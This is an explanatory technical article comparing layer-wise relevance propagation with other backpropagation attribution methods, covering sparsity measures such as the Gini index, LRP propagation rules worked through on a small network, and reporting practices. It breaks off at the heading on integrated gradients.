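# Layer-wise relevance propagation compared with other backpropagation attribution methods: sparse, pixel-level maps and the concept explanations built on them

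## What do "sparse" and "pixel-exact" mean for an attribution map?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single outputs of a neural network. For an image classifier, a network trained to name what an image shows, it scores every pixel by how much it contributed to a chosen output, such as the score for "cat". These scores form an attribution map, usually viewed as a heatmap with stronger colours for stronger scores. LRP dates from 2015 and is one of dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Users therefore need a reason to choose one method over another, and a common reason for choosing LRP is that its maps are supposed to be sparse and exact to the pixel.

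### From image to score and back

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional layer, the classic kind for images, small filters slide over the grid, and each filter produces its own grid, called a channel. The numbers in a channel are called activations, and a high activation means that the pattern the filter responds to is present at that place. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to larger things such as fur or wheels. The last layers combine these activations into one score per class. A final function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, but attribution methods mostly start from the score before softmax, because the probability of "cat" also rises when the score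 for "dog" falls.

A concept is a feature the network has learned, such as "wheel". It corresponds either to a single channel in a layer or to a direction in the layer's activations, which is a fixed weighting of the layer's channels.

The simplest attribution map comes from the gradient, the list of derivatives of the class score with respect to every input number:

R_i = ∂f_c / ∂x_i

Here f_c is the score for class c, x_i is one input number, and R_i is its entry in the map. If the derivative is 0.5, raising that input by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.005. The network first runs forwards on the image and stores its activations. A single backward pass then computes all the derivatives with the chain rule, starting at the class score and multiplying in each layer's derivatives until it reaches the pixels. LRP also works back through the layers, but it passes back shares of the score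 instead of derivatives and splits them according to its own propagation rules.

A backward pass takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many pixels the image has. Altering the image and watching the score instead takes a new run for every alteration. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that means 50,176 runs to cover one pixel at a time, or 196 runs to cover square patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which produce a coarser map. Some backpropagation methods also take more computation than others. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a baseline and the real one, and needs a backward pass for each. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried between 300 and 30,000 steps per image to get the average precise enough.

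### The claim of 2024

In *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) test whether object detectors, networks that find and name the objects in an image, use a given concept. Their test sends a backward pass through the concept's direction. They chose LRP for that pass "for its sparse and pixel-exact attributions", but note that any other local backpropagation method would work ("local" means that it explains one image rather than the network as a whole). Their experiments vary how the concept's direction is found but always use LRP, so they do not test whether another method would have given worse maps.

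Earlier in the same paper, Motzkus and colleagues credit LRP with good "sparsity and accuracy" and say it focuses "rather on complete features than individual pixels". That focus is compatible with "pixel-exact" only if the term means something weaker than it first suggests. It also conflicts somewhat with "sparse", because a map that covers a whole wheel spreads its total over more pixels than a map that picks out a few points on the rim.

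To support the claim that the maps are sparse and accurate, they cite the published version of the benchmark by Arras and colleagues. That benchmark scores a map by how much of it falls on the right object, which is relevant to accuracy but doesn't measure sparsity. A map could get full marks by spreading its scores evenly over a large object and putting nothing elsewhere.

### Three meanings of "pixel-exact"

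In its weakest sense, "pixel-exact" means that the map has a separate score for each pixel. LRP, the plain gradient and integrated gradients all meet this standard. They give a score for every input number, three per pixel, which the user then pools into one. Grad-CAM has a lower resolution because it adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, and stretches the result to the size of the image. In the network that Arras and colleagues used, four convolutional layers shrink an image of 128 × 128 pixels to a grid of 7 × 7, so a Grad-CAM map is made from 49 values smoothed over 16,384 pixels. Resolution is therefore a reason to prefer LRP to Grad-CAM, but not to the other methods that go back to the input.

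"Exact" may also mean that the scores fall in the right place, which is localisation. The crudest test is the pointing game. As *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) defines it, the map passes if its single highest score lies inside a mask of the true region. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image already does well on this, because photographers put things in the middle. They propose two finer measures, both running from 0 to 1:

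- Relevance mass accuracy is the sum of the scores inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image.
- Relevance rank accuracy takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask, and gives the fraction of them that lie inside it.

On the simpler questions, the target object covers 428 pixels on average, so a map that spread relevance evenly over the image would have a mass accuracy of about 0.026.

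All such tests assume that the network used the object. This is doubtful for photographs, because classifiers are known to miss a cow on a beach and to detect sheep in an empty green landscape. Arras and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial images of simple solids on a uniform grey surface. The network answers questions about each image, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The background holds no information, so a network that answers correctly has very probably used the sphere.

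What most people want from an explanation is a third thing, faithfulness: the scores should reflect what the network actually used. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turn this into a correlation. Pick a random set S of input features, replace them with a neutral baseline value, and record how far the output drops. Repeat this for many sets of the same size. Faithfulness is the correlation, across the sets, between the drop and the summed scores of the features in S:

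faithfulness = corr_S ( Σ_{i∈S} R_i , f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

Pixel flipping is a similar test that removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how fast the class score falls. Both tests share a weakness: the altered images may look like nothing in the training data, and the network's output on them may then be poor evidence of how it handled the original. The size of the removed pieces also matters. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions instead of single pixels when it tests coarse maps like those from Grad-CAM, on the grounds that single pixels do not match the resolution of such maps. It adds that no metric is neutral between families of attribution methods.

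An attribution map can be exact in one sense but not in another. An edge detector produces a crisp map with a value for every pixel, and much of the map will lie on objects, but it doesn't depend on the network at all. Arras and colleagues give an example of the opposite, in which their network output "brown" for a question about the colour of a yellow rubber ball. Every attribution method in the comparison scored 0.0 for mass accuracy, and the heatmaps highlighted a small brown cylinder nearby. They completely failed to locate the ball, but they probably show correctly why the network output "brown".

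### Measuring sparsity

The case for sparse maps is that people can take in only a few reasons at a time. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a loan decision, where customers and regulators want the few factors that mattered. They call an attribution sparse if irrelevant or weakly relevant features get negligible scores. They measure sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for wealth inequality. Recent papers on saliency maps, such as *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) and *H-Sets* (2026), also use this index.

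To compute it, drop the signs of the n scores and sort them from smallest to largest, so that |R|(i) is the i-th smallest. Then

G = 2 Σ i·|R|(i) / (n Σ |R|(i)) − (n + 1)/n

The absolute values of the five scores 9, −1, 0, 0, 0, in ascending order, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 9, and they total 10. Their sum weighted by rank is 4·1 + 5·9 = 49, so G = 98/50 − 6/5 = 0.76. For the even list 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, the weighted sum is 30, so G = 60/50 − 6/5 = 0.

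Two other measures of sparsity are entropy and the 80% share. Entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i = |R_i| / Σ|R| is each score's share of the absolute total, treated as a probability. Bhatt and colleagues call this the complexity of an explanation. It is 0 when one feature has the entire total and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n shares are equal, so a low value means a sparse map. The 80% share, the simplest measure, is the fraction of units (pixels or concepts) needed to reach 80% of the total absolute score, adding from the largest score down.

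| Scores | Gini index | Entropy | Units needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.61 | 4 of 5 (80%) |

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checked fifteen measures, several of them forms of entropy, against six requirements, and only the Gini index met them all. One requirement is that moving some of a large score to a small one must lower sparsity. Another is that multiplying every score by the same number must leave sparsity unchanged, which matters because attribution methods differ widely in the size of their scores. A third is that duplicating the whole list of scores must also leave sparsity unchanged. Entropy as defined above fails this requirement, because duplicating the list increases it by ln 2.

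Copying each cell of a 7 × 7 map into an equal block of pixels leaves the Gini index unchanged. A blurry map can therefore be as "sparse" as a sharp one, so a high index is not evidence of high resolution. When a single score accounts for the whole total, the index reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of scores. This maximum is almost 1 for the pixels of an image but only 0.8 for five concepts.

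A claim that one method is "sparser" means little unless the reader knows the measure, because some authors use the word for a different quantity. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which deals with text, defines sparsity as the share of scores whose absolute value is at least 0.1, so a lower number is better, as long as it isn't zero. The list 9, −1, 0, 0, 0 gives 40%. Dividing every score by 20 lowers this to 20%, although the scores keep the same proportions. Hurley and Rickard object to thresholds for a similar reason, which is that the result depends on where the threshold is set.

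How the three colour scores are pooled can also change the result. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of pooling and found that sums of squares generally gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring makes large scores larger relative to small ones. For example, the list 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 has a Gini index of 0.40, while the list of its squares has a Gini index of 0.53. Two papers that pool differently can therefore report different sparsity for the same method on the same network.

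None of these measures depends on whether the map is true. Bhatt and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives every feature an equal score may be faithful but hard to use. Conversely, a map that puts all its weight on one arbitrary pixel has the highest possible Gini index. Quantus, a widely used software toolkit for evaluating explanations, puts sparseness in a separate category from localisation and faithfulness, but its documentation describes the Gini measure as a test of whether only highly scored features are "truly predictive of the model output". The formula cannot test that because it uses only the scores, not the network. The documentation does warn that a metric may fail to measure what its inventor intended.

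Sparsity depends on the network as well as the attribution method. Chalasani and colleagues trained image classifiers both normally and adversarially, meaning on images slightly altered to increase the network's error as much as possible. Integrated gradients gave markedly sparser maps for the adversarially trained networks, which lost little accuracy on ordinary images. Comparing LRP with other methods is therefore informative only when the network, pooling and sparsity measure are the same.

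## How does layer-wise relevance propagation score every pixel?

LRP passes back shares of the class score, and the size of each share depends on the propagation rule. Users choose from about half a dozen rules and often use different ones in different parts of a network. The choice affects how sparse the map is and even whether a pixel counts for or against the class.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They applied it to neural networks and to "bag of words" classifiers, an older kind that counts small visual patterns. They wanted pixel scores that add up to the classifier's output, which the gradient doesn't provide because it isn't directly related to how high that output is. The web page *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute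 where several of the inventors worked, lists later extensions to recurrent networks and clustering.

### The basic rule and conservation

A unit is a single number that a layer computes, such as one entry of a channel. Unit j takes the activations a_i of the layer below, multiplies each by a weight w_ij, and adds a constant b_j, the bias:

z_ij = a_i · w_ij

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of input i to unit j. A ReLU then keeps z_j if it is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise.

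The backward pass starts by setting the relevance of the chosen output to its score, R = f_c(x), and the relevance of all other outputs to 0. Each unit j then gives every input a share of its relevance in proportion to that input's contribution:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input usually feeds many units, so its relevance is the sum of what it gets from all of them:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Relevance passes through the ReLU itself unchanged.

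Without biases, the shares z_ij / z_j of one unit add up to 1, so the unit passes on exactly the relevance it received. Swapping the order of two sums shows that the total stays the same from one layer to the next:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j R_i←j = Σ_j Σ_i R_i←j = Σ_j R_j

This property is called conservation. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the pixel scores add up to the class score. Biases disturb conservation because they are also assigned part of the relevance. For example, if a unit has contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of −1, then z_j = 2. With R_j = 2, its inputs are assigned 2 and 1, which add up to 3, and the bias is assigned the remaining −1.

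Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, list conservation as one aspect of faithfulness. It is a weak one, as Bach and colleagues had shown with a counterexample. For a classifier that adds up its inputs' contributions, they divided the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so evidence against the class can look like evidence for it. Bach and colleagues therefore defined LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can meet, rather than as one algorithm.

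### A network worked by hand

Take a network with three inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, all without biases:

h1 = x1 + x2 − x3

h2 = −x1 + 2·x2 + x3

output = h1 + 2·h2

For the input (2, 1, 1), h1 = 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and h2 = −2 + 2 + 1 = 1, so the output is 2 + 2·1 = 4.

At the output, h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes 2·1 = 2. Each gets half of the relevance of 4, so R(h1) = 2 and R(h2) = 2. The basic rule then divides these amounts among the inputs:

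- The contributions to h1 are 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 2. Multiplying each by 2/2 gives 2, 1 and −1.
- The contributions to h2 are −2, 2 and 1, which add up to 1. Multiplying each by 2/1 gives −4, 4 and 2.

The sums for the three inputs are (−2, 5, 1), which total 4. The scores for x1 and x3 match the effect of removing each input: setting x1 to 0 raises the output from 4 to 6, and setting x3 to 0 lowers it from 4 to 3. But setting x2 to 0 lowers the output by 3, not 5, because h2 would fall to −1 and the ReLU stops it at 0. The basic rule treats every active unit as if it stayed active, and in this network its scores equal gradient × input.

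Unit h2 had a relevance of 2 and passed on −4 to one input and a total of +6 to the other two. Such large opposite amounts arise whenever contributions nearly cancel, and if the contributions cancel completely, the formula divides by zero. Samek and colleagues report that the basic rule gives noisy maps in deep networks, and they recommend the rule only for simple functions such as the very top layers.

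### The ε rule

The ε rule enlarges the denominator by a constant:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε·sign(z_j)) · R_j

A unit now passes on only the fraction |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) of what the basic rule would give, and the rest disappears. With ε = 1 below the hidden layer of the example:

- For h1 the denominator is 2 + 1 = 3. Multiplying the contributions 2, 1 and −1 by 2/3 gives 1.33, 0.67 and −0.67.
- For h2 the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. Multiplying −2, 2 and 1 by 2/2 gives −2, 2 and 1.

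The result is (−0.67, 2.67, 0.33), which adds up to 2.33, so the rule has absorbed 1.67 of the relevance. The more weakly activated unit, h2, lost half of its share, while h1 lost only a third. Samek and colleagues call this a "sparsification effect" because ε pushes the relevance that passes through weakly activated units towards zero.

The strength of the effect depends on the size of the activations as well as on ε. Arras and colleagues used ε = 0.001. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used 0.1, and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used 1, but these values are not comparable between networks. Multiplying the weights into h2 by ten and dividing its weight at the output by ten would leave the network's output unchanged for every input. But h2 would then pass on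 10/11 of its relevance instead of half, and the scores would change to (−2.30, 4.30, 1.15).

### Rules that favour positive contributions

The z+ rule drops all negative contributions. Writing z_ij+ for max(0, z_ij):

R_i←j = z_ij+ / Σ_i z_ij+ · R_j

In the example, the positive contributions to h1 are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 gets 2/3 of h1's relevance and x2 gets 1/3, or 1.33 and 0.67. The positive contributions to h2 are 2 from x2 and 1 from x3, which get 1.33 and 0.67. Adding each input's shares gives (1.33, 2, 0.67).

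The z+ rule never produces a negative score from a positive one. This makes the map less noisy, because no unit passes on more than it received. But x1 now has a positive score even though removing it would raise the output, because x1 helped to activate h1 and the rule ignores its negative contribution to h2. A z+ map therefore shows which inputs helped to activate the units that mattered, but an input's net effect may still be negative.

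The γ rule is a compromise. It adds γ times the positive part of each weight, so that positive weights count for more but negative ones still count:

R_i←j = a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij+) / Σ_i a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij+) · R_j

With γ = 1, positive contributions double:

- For h1 they become 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5. Multiplying by 2/5 gives 1.6, 0.8 and −0.4.
- For h2 they become −2, 4 and 2, which add up to 4. Multiplying by 2/4 gives −1, 2 and 1.

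The result is (0.6, 2.8, 0.6). With γ = 0 the formula is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches z+.

The αβ rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

R_i←j = (α · z_ij+ / Σ_i z_ij+ − β · z_ij− / Σ_i z_ij−) · R_j

Here z_ij− is min(0, z_ij), and conservation requires α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 (α1β0 for short), this rule is the same as the z+ rule, as long as the activations in the layer below are not negative. With α = 2 and β = 1, unit h1 passes on (2.67, 1.33, −2) and h2 passes on (−2, 2.67, 1.33), which add up to (0.67, 4, −0.67). The relevance scores of x1 and x3 now have the opposite signs from those under the basic rule.

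*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the β part as "counter-relevance", which goes to inputs in proportion to how much they inhibited the unit. The total is always β·R_j, however weak the inhibition. If a unit's positive contributions add up to 100 and its only negative contribution is −0.01, the input behind that contribution still gets −R_j when β = 1. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommended α = 2 and β = 1 partly because the heatmaps were "nice-looking and sharp", but that is not evidence that their signs are right.

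### Rules for the pixels

The γ and αβ rules assume that inputs are zero or positive. This is true of activations after a ReLU but may not be true of pixel values, since many networks subtract an average colour first. Pixels coded as 0, often black ones, are also a problem. All the rules so far multiply by the input's value, so such a pixel gets no relevance even if its darkness activated the filter.

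The bounded-pixel rule, or zB rule, uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, l_i and u_i. It replaces the contribution z_ij with

x_i·w_ij − l_i·w_ij+ − u_i·w_ij−

A pixel's term is the weight times the pixel's distance above its minimum if the weight is positive, or the size of the weight times the distance below its maximum if the weight is negative. A dark pixel with a negative weight therefore gets a positive share. With a range of 0 to 2 in the example, the terms are 2, 1 and 1 for h1, and 0, 2 and 1 for h2. The inputs get (1, 0.5, 0.5) from h1 and (0, 1.33, 0.67) from h2, for a total of (1, 1.83, 1.17).

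The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs. In a convolutional layer, this spreads the relevance evenly over the patch that the filter covers, which is meant to lower the resolution. The w² rule, for inputs without fixed bounds, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which gives (1, 2, 1) in the example.

The table shows the results of all these rules below the hidden layer, with the Gini index as a measure of sparsity. For three scores, the index can be at most 0.67.

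| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| ε = 1 | −0.67 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.42 |
| z+ (α1β0) | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.22 |
| γ = 1 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.37 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.67 | 4 | −0.67 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Bounded pixel, 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 1.17 | 4 | 0.14 |
| w² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.17 |
| Flat | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 0 |

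We can't infer from three inputs how the rules would rank on photographs. But the results do show that the sparsity of an LRP map depends on the rule, since the index ranges from 0 to 0.42 for the same network and input.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules look like a collection of tricks, and deep Taylor decomposition, a framework from 2017, is an attempt to derive them from one principle. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by a sum with one term per input:

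f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x̃)

If f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum can serve as attributions. For a whole deep network this works badly, because its gradients are noisy and few of the many possible reference points are meaningful. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands one unit at a time. It assumes that the unit's relevance is its activation times a constant, R_j = c_j · a_j. An active ReLU unit is a linear function of its inputs, so the expansion has no error, and input i gets

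R_i←j = (a_i − ã_i) · w_ij · c_j

where ã is the reference point. Each rule then corresponds to a choice of ã. In the example, c = 1 for h1 and c = 2 for h2. The basic rule corresponds to a reference point at zero. The ε rule shrinks the actual input by the factor ε / (a_j + ε), which is 1/3 for h1 and 1/2 for h2. At these points the two units still have relevances of 0.67 and 1, and their sum is the 1.67 that the rule absorbed. For z+, only the inputs with positive weights shrink, until the unit reaches 0. That happens at (0.67, 0.33, 1) for h1 and at (2, 0.67, 0.67) for h2.

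A z+ map has no single baseline image, because each unit has its own baseline. This makes it hard to describe what the image is being compared with.

Another weakness is the assumption that c_j is constant. This holds exactly at the output, but further down c_j also depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence, which makes the approximation plausible but doesn't bound the error. The framework also doesn't cover the flat rule or αβ with β above 0. Most importantly, it leaves the reference point open, so it justifies both the basic rule, which gives x1 a score of −2, and z+, which gives x1 a score of 1.33. Samek and colleagues prefer ε and γ to the basic rule because their reference points are closer to the data. This criterion is reasonable but doesn't follow from the Taylor expansion.

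### Composites

Most users apply different rules to different layers. Samek and colleagues suggest ε for the uppermost convolutions and the dense layers at the top, where every unit connects to every unit below. They suggest γ or α1β0 for the lower convolutions and the bounded-pixel rule for the pixels. They favour positive contributions in the convolutions because it is hard to identify each pixel's positive or negative effect after many nonlinear layers, so assigning relevance to a group of pixels is more practical.

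This fits the remark by Motzkus and colleagues that LRP focuses on complete features, but it weakens their claim that the maps are pixel-exact.

Researchers disagree about which rule to use in which layers. Sarpong and Commey place γ in the upper layers, while Samek and colleagues place it in the lower convolutions. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) allows either γ or ε in the higher layers. Results are also mixed on whether composites are better than a single rule. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which composites were more faithful than any single rule, but in the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, α1β0 in all layers did better than a mixture with ε. Samek and colleagues add that on ordinary image classifiers, α1β0 alone tends to be too unselective, spreading relevance too widely.

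*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* criticises the need to adjust ε, γ, α and β, or to mix rules, for each dataset. Samek and colleagues consider the parameters useful because users can tune them when they have an objective measure of explanation quality. For users without one, they recommend α1β0 in every hidden layer as a default, since it has no parameter to set. They don't discuss that a score on the benchmark used for tuning will overstate how well LRP performs compared with methods that have nothing to tune.

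Some parameters have no effect in the layer where they are applied. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applied ε = 1 in the dense classification layer of a network for tissue images and the αβ rule in the convolutions, then normalised the maps to between −1 and 1. If the backward pass starts from a single class score, all contributions in the last layer have the same denominator, so ε multiplies the whole map by one factor, which the normalisation removes. ε can only change the pattern of a map in layers closer to the input, where several units with different activations pass on relevance.

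Changing the rule in just one layer can change the scores considerably. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that meteorologists use as a model of chaos. They compared a version that used the ε rule (ε = 0.1) in every layer with two that replaced it with γ or α1β0 in the second-to-last layer only. The signed scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those of gradient × input for the ε and γ versions, but only 0.68 for the α1β0 version.

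### Batch normalisation, pooling and skip connections

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each channel. After training, the shift and scale are fixed numbers, so the layer computes

y = g·(z − m)/s + c

where m and s are the mean and spread the network stored during training, and g and c are learned. If z comes from a convolution with weights w and bias b, one convolution with weights w·g/s and bias (b − m)·g/s + c gives the same y. Samek and colleagues recommend merging the two layers in this way before running LRP. The network's outputs stay the same, but LRP has one layer fewer to pass through.

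Merging can change the map considerably. Suppose two inputs contribute 1 and −2 to a convolution, so that z = −1, and batch normalisation multiplies this by −1 to give y = 1. The second input made y positive. Applying the z+ rule to the two layers separately gives all the relevance to the first input, because only that input contributes positively to z. After merging, the contributions are −1 and 2, so the z+ rule gives the relevance to the second input. The basic rule gives the same result either way.

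In the network of Arras and colleagues, batch normalisation comes after the ReLU, so it can only merge with the following convolution. Merging also helps because normalised activations can be negative, which the γ and αβ rules are not designed for. After merging, the next convolution takes its non-negative inputs directly from the ReLU. Arras and colleagues tried LRP with and without merging. Without merging, they used the convolution's rule for batch normalisation.

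Pooling layers, which shrink a channel, are easier to handle. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each patch, so all the relevance goes to the unit that had this value. An average-pooling layer is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

A skip connection carries activations past one or more layers and adds them to the result, as in the ResNet family of image networks. LRP can treat the sum y = p + q as a linear unit with two inputs and weights of 1, so the basic rule gives the inputs p/y and q/y of the relevance. Where the two paths separate, the unit that feeds both adds up the relevance it receives from each. If the layers produce p = 3, the skip connection carries q = 1 and the sum has a relevance of 4, the layers receive 3 and the skip connection receives 1. If p = −3, q = 4 and the sum has a relevance of 1, they receive −3 and 4, so cancellation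 is a problem here too. The rule used at each addition therefore determines how much the map reflects the skipped layers. In the second case, for example, the z+ rule would give all the relevance to the skip connection and none to the skipped layers.

Some networks also multiply activations. In recurrent networks, for example, a "gate" between 0 and 1 controls how much of a signal passes. Samek and colleagues compare three rules for dividing relevance between the signal and the gate: give it all to the signal, split it equally, or split it in proportion to their values. All three conserve relevance. In earlier experiments on standard recurrent networks, giving it all to the signal clearly worked best, though attention layers need separate rules.

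### Running cost

For each layer, a program computes the denominators using the rule's modified weights, divides each unit's relevance by its denominator, sends the quotients back through the same weights, and multiplies the result by the stored activations. Applying the z+ or γ rule to a layer therefore takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through it. The αβ rule with β above 0 takes about twice as much because it treats positive and negative contributions separately.

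VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, needs 15.5 billion multiplications and additions to process one image. By this estimate, a z+ map takes about 47 billion, including the forward pass. Samek and colleagues report that implementations on graphics processors compute hundreds of LRP maps per second. A map for another class needs a new backward pass but can reuse the forward pass. Programming LRP is a greater burden than running it, because it needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, whereas standard software computes gradients automatically.

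### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any paper that uses attributions. Several items matter for LRP maps: whether the explained output is a class score or a probability, any pooling, clipping or smoothing of the scores before display, which baseline applies, and how the method performed on at least one faithfulness test and one stability test. They call an attribution without these details "an underdetermined quantity".

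They count the rule for passing relevance backwards among the five choices that define an attribution method, yet none of the ten checklist items covers it. A paper could complete the checklist without stating the rule used in each layer or the values of ε and γ. The hand-worked network shows that nobody could then reproduce the map or even be sure of its signs.

Higgs and colleagues ask researchers to justify the rule they choose for each layer, because the rule also determines the reference point with which the map compares the input. They advise against α1β0 when a network predicts a quantity that can go up or down, because this rule discards the opposing evidence. It may still suit a question about what drives an extreme event, such as heavy rain. They also note that no theoretical basis yet exists for choosing rules in such regression tasks.

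Papers should give the formulas as well as the names of the rules, because conventions differ. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* states the condition for the αβ rule as α + β = 1, whereas most papers use α − β = 1, so "β = 1" may not mean the same thing in two papers. Higgs and colleagues write the ε rule without the sign function, which changes the result wherever z_j is negative, as the output of a regression network can be. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) reports its comparison of ε, z+, γ and αβ more fully. It gives formulas or descriptions for all four, states that relevance starts at the class score before softmax, and keeps the trained network and test data the same throughout, so any difference between the maps comes from the rules.

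## What do the other backpropagation methods compute?

Like LRP, some other backpropagation methods divide the class score into contributions. Others measure sensitivity, which is how much a small change in each pixel changes the score. In a linear model with the score Σ w_i·x_i, the sensitivity to an input is its weight w_i and its contribution is w_i·x_i, so an input of 0 contributes nothing, however large its weight. In a deep network, the weight of an input changes from image to image, and the methods handle this differently. The three-input network from the previous section, whose output h1 + 2·h2 is 4 for the input (2, 1, 1), shows where the methods agree and differ.

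### The plain gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the class score near a given image with a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixel values. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute value of the three colour derivatives, so their maps have one unsigned score per pixel.

In the example, h1 passes on 1·(1, 1, −1) and h2 passes on 2·(−1, 2, 1), so the gradient is (−1, 5, 1). The sum of these scores, 5, has no particular meaning.

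A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters, a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Gradient maps of photographs also look noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually altered an image by an amount too small to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed considerably, though the network classified every version of the image correctly. Researchers call this instability in deep networks gradient shattering. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that it causes the noise, but they acknowledge that the maps may be accurate and the network may really rely on scattered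 pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues also used gradient maps to locate objects. Because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, they needed a separate colour-segmentation algorithm to extend the marked pixels to the whole object.

### Gradient × input

Multiplying each derivative by the input's value turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

R_i = x_i · ∂f_c/∂x_i

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just A Black Box* that this is a linear estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the example, it gives (−2, 5, 1), as LRP's basic rule does, so it also overstates the effect of removing x2.

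The three scores add up to the output of 4. Scores add up to the output in every ReLU network without biases, because doubling the input doubles every activation and therefore the output. Sarpong and Commey state that the scores add up only if the network is linear, but that condition is too strict.

With biases, the scores no longer add up to the output. Suppose h2 has a bias of −0.5. Its activation falls from 1 to 0.5 and the output from 4 to 3, but the derivatives stay the same, so the scores still add up to 4. FullGrad, an extension that Sarpong and Commey describe, adds a term for each bias. Here the term is the bias (−0.5) times the derivative (2), or −1, which brings the total to 3.

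Maps from gradient × input usually look sharper than gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image. An edge between black and white can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. The same caution applies to LRP rules that multiply by the pixel's value, so a crisp outline in either kind of map is weak evidence that the network used the outline. Like those rules, gradient × input gives pixels coded as 0 a score of zero, so it can miss a black ball on a white background entirely.

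### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradients:

R_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f_c/∂x_i (x + noise_k)

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They recommend setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values, though they found that the best level depends on the image. They saw little change beyond 50 samples, which require 50 backward passes.

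The result still measures sensitivity, and its values don't add up to a fixed total. Sarpong and Commey note that it is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network's function if the program averages signed derivatives. This no longer holds if the program averages absolute values.

If the inputs in the example range from 0 to 2, 20% noise means σ = 0.4. Unit h1 stays active in nearly all noisy copies, but h2 is active in only about 85% of them. The average gradient is about (−0.69, 4.38, 0.69) instead of (−1, 5, 1). SmoothGrad therefore reduces the influence of units that are close to switching off, somewhat like LRP's ε rule.

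In this example, x1 = 2 is at the top of its range, so half of the noisy copies have an impossible value for x1. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add noise to the map, and puts the proportion of this noise as high as 12.6%.

### Integrated gradients

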